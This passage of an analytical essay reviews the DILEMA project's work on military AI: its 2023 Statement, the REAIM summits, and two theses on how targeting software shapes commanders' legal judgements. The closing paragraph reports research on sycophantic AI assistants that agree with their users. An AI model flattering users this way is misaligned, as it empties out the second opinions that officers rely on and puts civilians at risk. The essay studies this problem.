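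The commander's software shows why defining agency as impact might help. The software has no will of its own, so on the traditional account the commander is the only agent. But it determines which buildings the commander considers, and a regulator who looks only for agents with minds could miss this. Under the impact definition, the software counts as an agent whether or not it thinks.

Defining agency as impact has a drawback, because many things have an impact but cannot be held responsible, such as landmines and fog. The definition can help a regulator decide where to look, but deciding who should be held responsible for the result requires a further theory. Boutin had avoided treating machines as agents of the state partly because it might suggest that they have moral agency. Soltanzadeh's definition does not imply this, but a court or a diplomat could easily misunderstand the word "agency".

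### The DILEMA Statement

In January 2023 six members of the team set out their recommendations to policymakers in the ten-point *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. The signatories were Boutin, Klonowska, Pacholska, Soltanzadeh, Woodcock and Zurek. The Asser Institute released the statement on 8 February, a week before the Dutch government hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague.

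The Statement begins by arguing that international talks should extend beyond autonomous weapons, especially to software that supports intelligence, surveillance and the search for targets. It adds that governments should consider what happens when several AI systems interact.

The team recommended the notion of human agency and asked designers to study how people and machines work together instead of comparing their abilities. It said that AI can improve lawful decision-making, but that armed forces should not delegate decisions that require human judgement for legal or moral reasons.

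The team wanted companies to involve users, lawyers and ethicists when they develop military AI. It repeated Boutin's argument that states are responsible for lawful design before anyone uses a system. The team also recommended that people define precise criteria for identifying human targets, and that AI used in targeting undergo Article 36 review and certification, followed by monitoring in use. It also wanted soldiers, policymakers and developers to learn about risks such as automation bias.

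The Statement does not say which decisions require human judgement, though this may be the question that matters most to a commander or a software engineer. It would have been hard to agree on a list without settling whether proportionality belongs on it. Zurek signed the Statement, and a week after its release he and his co-authors published a design in which a machine performs the proportionality test. Their article is more open to delegation than the Statement, but the two do not strictly contradict each other, because the article leaves it to the armed forces to decide what to delegate.

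The Statement is also partly at odds with Soltanzadeh's view of agency. It links agency to perception and deliberation, and a year later he considered capacities of this kind an inadequate basis for the concept. Its advice to study relationships instead of isolated abilities is much closer to his view.

### Agency or control?

The Statement's central claim is that agency describes relations between people and AI better than meaningful human control does. Klonowska defended this claim in a panel discussion at the Hague summit, and Woodcock (2023) wrote up the discussion in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. Klonowska objected that the word "control" assumes people can control the machine. It also suggests that they judge a situation independently, although nobody can fully separate their judgement from the software's influence. The word also turns the matter into a yes-or-no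 question, when much depends on circumstances such as whether the user has one hour to decide or five.

These are good reasons to prefer the concept of agency for studying decision-support software. Asking what a commander can perceive draws attention to buildings the software left off the screen, which having a veto does not reveal.

Agency is less convincing as a legal standard because it comes in degrees, and the Statement does not specify how far software may narrow a commander's agency before the attack becomes unlawful. Supporters of control can offer something closer to a test, the "tracing condition" in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account of the idea. It requires that at least one person be able to appreciate the machine's limits and, at the same time, be aware that others will attribute its behaviour to that person.

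Suppose the programmers know that the targeting software often mistakes homes for weapons stores, but think that checking is the commander's job. The commander accepts this responsibility but overestimates the software. Neither meets the condition, so the software is outside meaningful human control even though a person approves every strike. This answers much of Klonowska's criticism, since the test covers what people understand as well as the operator's veto.

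Zurek and colleagues also found the older notion of meaningful human control helpful. On their reading, commanders who delegate a task must still know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave and consider how the enemy might interfere with it. Boutin and Woodcock had themselves written a chapter on realising "(meaningful) human control", listed under 2022 in the Asser Institute's *Publications*. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls meaningful human control a substantive legal proposal with concrete implications for procurement and training, but does not recommend that Australia adopt it as a separate standard.

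At the panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC was more relaxed about the terminology. He thought a focus on control, agency or "human-centred AI" was valuable because it ties the debate to legal and ethical duties. Agency and control can work together, since agency helps researchers find out how software distorts a decision and control gives negotiators a minimum to demand. The team showed that the older notion of control is incomplete, but not that diplomats should give it up.

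### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

More than 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the Hague summit on 15 and 16 February 2023. The DILEMA panel was one of its 35 breakout sessions. Boutin chaired it, and the speakers were Klonowska, Davison, Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO and Gregor Pavlin of Thales. TNO and Thales were both in the project's original consortium.

Davison said that programmers cannot code legal judgements into a system and can provide only a technical stand-in for them. By coincidence, the journal published Zurek's article on the law-abiding device the same day. Van Diggelen was also wary of such a device. He thought a system could calculate the safety of troops or a mission's chances of success, but that a person should make the trade-off between them. He suggested that software could show the pros and cons of several actions instead of a single recommendation, so that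 users could spot mistakes more easily.

Pavlin thought people could catch errors more easily when software only detects objects in satellite images than when it proposes what to do. Davison also questioned the military enthusiasm for speed, and asked whether the law sets a speed limit if it requires human judgement. He gave the example of an armed force that targets men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. These criteria are not a lawful basis for an attack, and software that learned the pattern would repeat the violation.

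The summit produced a non-binding Call to Action for states. Both it and the Statement describe military AI as a broader subject than autonomous weapons and state that people must remain responsible for its use. The Statement goes further, particularly on the review of targeting software. The timing alone does not show that the team influenced the Call's text. In November 2023 the project held a public roundtable on what should come next, and the Asser Institute listed both documents as background reading. Boutin spoke there about states' duties when they develop and acquire military AI, alongside speakers from PAX and Utrecht University.

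The second summit, organised by South Korea's foreign and defence ministries, opened in Seoul on 9 September 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024). DILEMA's session that day was about explainability, the ability to describe how a system works in terms people can understand. The Asser Institute's *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (2024) lists Marta Bo as chair and Woodcock as a speaker, alongside an American military lawyer based in Korea, an engineer and a philosopher. They were to discuss whether law, ethics or military practice requires explainability, and how to make explanations usable under operational conditions. These questions also apply to Zurek's device, which combines explicit legal tests with opaque scoring.

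States at Seoul endorsed another non-binding document, the Blueprint for Action. They kept the language of human judgement and control over the use of force instead of following the Statement's advice to think in terms of agency.

The Dutch government had also launched a Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM) at the first summit, with HCSS as its secretariat. The commission published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Like the DILEMA team, the commissioners looked beyond autonomous weapons and wanted developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the start. Their report is much broader, with guidance for states and industry and proposed red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making, which the Statement does not mention.

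The commission and the project had people in common. Ingvild Bode, who had given a DILEMA lecture, and Zena Assaad, the engineer at the Seoul session, were on the commission's expert advisory group. Tim Sweijs, another DILEMA lecturer, was its scientific adviser. None of the Statement's six authors appears among the commissioners, the expert advisers or the people thanked for comments. Ideas could have passed between the two groups through these contacts, but similar recommendations were common by then, and there is no direct evidence that the commission took its recommendations from DILEMA.

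Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*, the commission's members were active throughout. It is unclear whether the Asser Institute took part. DILEMA's funding had ended by then, and the project's list of events stops in autumn 2024.

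## How AI changes legal judgement in military practice

Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock, the project's two doctoral researchers, defended their theses at the University of Amsterdam on 18 and 25 March 2026. Both studied commanders who still make the final decision but use software to help them, and both concluded that such software can change what commanders regard as lawful.

The university lists the theses as *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) and *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), and will release the full texts in March 2028. Until then, the arguments are public only in summaries, tables of contents, related articles and interviews, which give the conclusions but little of the detailed evidence.

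### What sixteen interviews can show

Klonowska interviewed sixteen people between January 2022 and August 2024, nine of them in 2024, and made field observations. She spoke to Dutch and American military practitioners, NATO staff and a researcher at TNO. She names eight of them, including the commander of a US Navy drone unit and the head of the law department at West Point, the American military academy. The other eight, four Dutch and four American, are anonymous.

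AI's promoters say it will make military decisions better and faster. Klonowska found that armed forces were adopting it slowly and with difficulty. They needed good data, specialised training and people who could cope with new kinds of uncertainty.

Interviews like these can help explain how a problem arises, such as why soldiers ignore a tool their army has paid for, but not how common the problem is or how often a system picks the wrong target. People who run AI programmes may also describe them too favourably. Nobody on the list is from the Israeli or Ukrainian armed forces, although Klonowska discusses the use of AI in both wars.

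Her findings on performance also date from August 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. In March 2026 she still thought that "these systems are not advanced; the aspirations are". Yet according to an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, US Central Command said it had struck more than a thousand targets in Iran within 24 hours and credited AI-assisted systems with the pace, so adoption is evidently no longer slow everywhere. However, the number of strikes does not show how many targets were correct, and much of Klonowska's legal argument would apply to better systems too.

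### Repairing software during a war

Klonowska uses the term "techno-legal tinkering" for the constant modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of military AI, which also shapes legal norms. It starts with a mismatch between a model's training data and conditions on the battlefield. When performance drops, engineers adjust the software, sometimes at the front line, and they have to adjust it again when the weather or the enemy's tactics change.

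Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that this work is necessary but creates more uncertainty. Armed forces usually cannot test the updates adequately, and a small change to the code can have large consequences. Suppose the commander's targeting software mistakes homes for weapons stores when it rains, and engineers retrain it overnight on rainy footage. The updated software may recognise homes better in rain but worse in bright sunshine, and nobody will have had time to check.

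The legal effect is more gradual. People tolerate a fault more easily when they expect the next update to fix it. After months of this, commanders may regard frequent errors as a normal condition of war. The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done, so a habit shared by many of them can influence what counts as reasonable.

This is a plausible risk, though sixteen interviews cannot measure how far standards have moved. Experience could also make standards stricter, because a unit that knows its software fails in the rain has less excuse for trusting it then.

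### One screen at Task Force 59

Klonowska's main case is Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that brings drones and AI into operations at sea in the Middle East. She interviewed its commander, Michael Brasseur, and the Dutch envoy to the unit in spring 2023. She also cites reports on Digital Horizon, a three-week exercise in late 2022 with 15 unmanned systems.

The unit wanted a "single pane of glass", a dashboard that combines many streams of data into one picture of the battlefield. Klonowska found many private companies and layers of connected systems behind that screen. One program might detect ships in drone footage, while another picks out those that leave the usual shipping routes. An officer who wanted to know why a boat had appeared on the screen might need answers from several companies.

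The dashboard also influences what officers think about. It may flag a fishing boat as an anomaly for changing course to avoid a storm, and miss a smuggler who keeps to the normal route. Human analysts also have to filter information, and an unfiltered screen would be useless. But an officer can ask an analyst what they left out, which is much harder when several companies' software has done the filtering.

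### A score of 90% is not legal certainty

Recognition software often attaches a confidence score to its result, such as "weapons store, 90%". In the Asser Institute's *The calls for 'human judgement' in AI warfare are not matched* (2025), Klonowska explained that the score is only a statistical estimate of how likely an object is to belong to a certain class. It does not always reflect the system's reliability. A commander could easily misread the 90% as the chance that the building is a lawful target.

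The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and it has a similar rule for homes and schools. When software labels a building a weapons store, a commander must therefore consider everything known about the building, including whether the weapons are still there, because the software may have identified them correctly from footage that is a week old.

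Good test results can mislead in a related way. Suppose engineers test the software on 100 weapons stores and 100 homes. It finds 90 of the stores and wrongly flags 5 homes, so about 95% of its alerts are correct. The army then uses it in a town with 10 weapons stores and 1,000 homes. At the same error rates, it flags 9 stores and 50 homes, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens in any search for rare targets among many similar objects.

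Klonowska found that armed forces struggled to interpret confidence scores and that the scores often frustrated users. One of her section titles quotes the complaint "Just Tell Me if it's Right". Some armed forces experimented with setting a minimum score in advance so that users would reject the system less often. With a minimum of 80%, a commander would never see a result that scored 79% and might treat one that scored 81% as settled, although the minimum would not have changed the evidence.

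### Who decides what is reasonable?

Engineers might try to avoid these problems by teaching software what a reasonable commander would do. Klonowska thinks this cannot produce an objective standard, partly because people disagree about whose judgement should count. Her *Designing for Reasonableness* (Lieber Institute, 2024) recounts how the legal scholars Blank, Corn and Jensen thought that judging an attack required solid experience of military operations. Dill, also a legal scholar, answered that weighing military gain against human life draws on basic moral commitments and is not a technical military skill.

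An engineer who needs examples of reasonable attacks has to take a side in this dispute, because the software will learn a different view if officers label the examples than if members of the public do. Klonowska concluded that such systems transfer authority to the people who choose the data and design the model. The same problem could arise with Tomasz Zurek's proposed device, if it learned its scores from human labels, and with Boutin's early plan to survey the public about values.

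Klonowska still thinks design can help. She expects software that offers several courses of action to encourage more reflection than software that gives a single answer.

In the thesis she proposed a standard of *reasonable reliance*, under which commanders should actively question whether it is reasonable to rely on a system in each situation and manage its uncertainties as part of their job. The commander with the "probable weapons store" might ask in what conditions the software fails, whether anyone has tested it since the last update, and whether another source confirms the label.

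The standard is more useful than a general demand for human judgement because an investigator could check whether the commander asked these questions. But a commander who receives a new proposal every two minutes has no time to ask them. To work, the standard would also have to apply to the senior officers who set that pace, or responsibility would fall on the person least able to meet it.

### From proportionality to the rest of the law

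Woodcock began with proportionality in a 2023 article in *Global Society*. She distinguished software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate from software that only supplies information, such as how many civilians are nearby, and concluded that recommendation software was unfit for the task. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), she reasoned that proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack and on a value judgement about human lives, whereas machine learning finds correlations in data.

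She was less categorical about software that only supplies information, but warned that its biases and opacity could still distort a commander's judgement. She was more sceptical in the article than in her earlier work with Zurek and others on a computational model of proportionality.

The thesis also covers distinction and precautions. Woodcock examined software that proposes targets, detects civilians and analyses their behaviour, and described three effects on legal reasoning.

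The software can change which facts a decision rests on. Woodcock gave the University of Amsterdam the example of a program that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs but turned out to be detecting only snow in the background. Targeting software might likewise associate weapons stores with a certain type of roof. The roof has no legal relevance, but the commander may see only the resulting label.

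AI can also turn a question of judgement, such as which precautions are "feasible", into a number. A commander who reads that a system is 95% accurate may decide no further check is needed, although the figure comes from a test. Woodcock wants commanders to have room to hesitate and use their experience, intuition and values, and fears that the speed of AI leaves too little time for this.

Finally, AI's use of statistics can change legal categories. In the university's example, AI is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman on the same road. His age and sex do not make him a combatant, but if armed forces sort people this way for years, "civilian" could in practice come to mean someone who does not resemble earlier targets.

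### How a system error becomes a reasonable mistake

Like Pacholska, Woodcock accepts that a reasonable mistake about a target may be lawful. She is concerned about what happens when the mistake comes from AI.

Suppose an army strikes 200 buildings on the advice of software that is wrong 5% of the time. Its planners can predict that about ten of the strikes will be mistaken, but no commander can tell which strikes those will be, because nobody can see how the software reached each result. Each commander can say that the error was unforeseeable, and a lawyer may accept every one as a reasonable mistake, even though the total was predictable.

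The problem is smaller if the army knows when its software fails. If tests have shown that the software confuses homes with weapons stores in the rain, a commander who trusts it then without another check has made a foreseeable mistake. Lawyers can also examine the decision to adopt a system with a 5% error rate. Woodcock calls for checks and balances that make commanders aware of the risks. These would help civilians only if commanders also had the time and authority to refuse a strike.

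### Should anyone compare humans with AI?

Klonowska and Woodcock criticised the common argument that people make terrible mistakes too, so armed forces should use whichever performs better, people or AI. In a joint chapter, which the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises, they argued that AI changes how people work and choose targets rather than simply replacing them. They also thought that figures for speed and accuracy create false expectations about real wars. In a comment to Stories of Purpose The Hague, they added that even a system that performs well can have unintended consequences because of how people interact with it.

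The chapter appears in the project's open-access book, *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh (2026).

Kevin Jon Heller had already defended the comparison in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He writes about autonomous weapons, but much of his argument also applies to decision support. He would allow such a weapon only where it can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and would make the state that wants to use it prove this. He expects these weapons to meet that standard fairly soon in some air and sea combat, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

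Heller points out that soldiers are also biased, and that fear, fatigue and anger impair their judgement. He adds that no training can prepare them for every situation or reproduce a real fear of death. He asks what the moral argument against using a machine would be if its unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than people's errors do. He also thinks that much of IHL depends on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, which machines could learn to recognise.

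DILEMA's Marta Bo took the opposing view in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). According to Heller, she argues that there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting decisions, and that complying with distinction and proportionality takes more than recognising objects. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) bases the case for human control on dignity and the importance of choice, so better performance by machines would not necessarily rebut it.

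Heller is right that armed forces cannot avoid comparing AI tools with the alternatives. A ministry deciding whether to buy targeting software has to ask whether civilians would be safer without it, and rejecting a tool that would save lives also leads to deaths. Klonowska herself accepts that AI could help commanders foresee the indirect effects of an attack, such as a hospital losing electricity after a strike on a power station.

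But Klonowska and Woodcock are right to compare a team that uses the software with the same team without it. The ministry should do the same, and count the total harm as well as the error rate. If a team carries out 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 300 strikes, the team makes 15 mistakes, and more civilians may die.

### From the theses to the United Nations and industry

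In June 2026 Woodcock and Bo took part in informal exchanges on military AI that the UN held in Geneva after a General Assembly resolution. According to the Asser Institute (2026), Bo welcomed the expansion of the discussion beyond autonomous weapons. The two researchers asked states to clarify which extra precautions commanders must take when using decision-support software. They also wanted states to look at how the software is used before any attack, for example in threat analysis that might influence a decision to go to war.

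Bo discussed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to help analysts filter drone footage, and again raised the difficulty of proving criminal intent. The Asser Institute linked her concerns to reports alleging that US forces used Maven in attacks on Iran, including one on a school in Minab. It is unclear whether AI caused that strike. The historian Kevin Baker has written that AI "got the blame" for the bombing and that the truth is "far more worrying".

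Companies also became a larger part of the debate. Klonowska noted that although IHL does not bind them directly, their design choices affect whether soldiers can obey it. She cited the early 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's Claude Code model in targeting operations. In her view, the dispute showed that such companies have considerable influence but knew little about how their systems would be used.

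Woodcock's next subject is industry's part in legal reasoning about military AI. The University of Amsterdam lists several talks she gave on it in late 2025, and she has since published *Industry development of military AI*, on how to put humanitarian law into practice from development to use. In *Who builds the war machine?* (2026), the Asser Institute announced a panel on the same theme, organised with the University of Amsterdam and PAX, for 1 December 2026 in Amsterdam. The planned speakers were Woodcock, Frank Slijper of PAX and Edward Madziwa of the UN's disarmament research institute.

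Jonathan Kwik's 2025 paper on sycophantic military AI is not part of DILEMA, but it is relevant to Woodcock's wish for room to hesitate. A doubtful officer might ask an AI assistant for a second opinion, which is worthless if the assistant tends to agree with its user. Kwik considers this a systematic problem in many large language models and recommends technical changes as well as better training and procedures for operators. A procedure could, for instance, require officers to ask "Who is in the building?" instead of "The building is clear, isn't it?"
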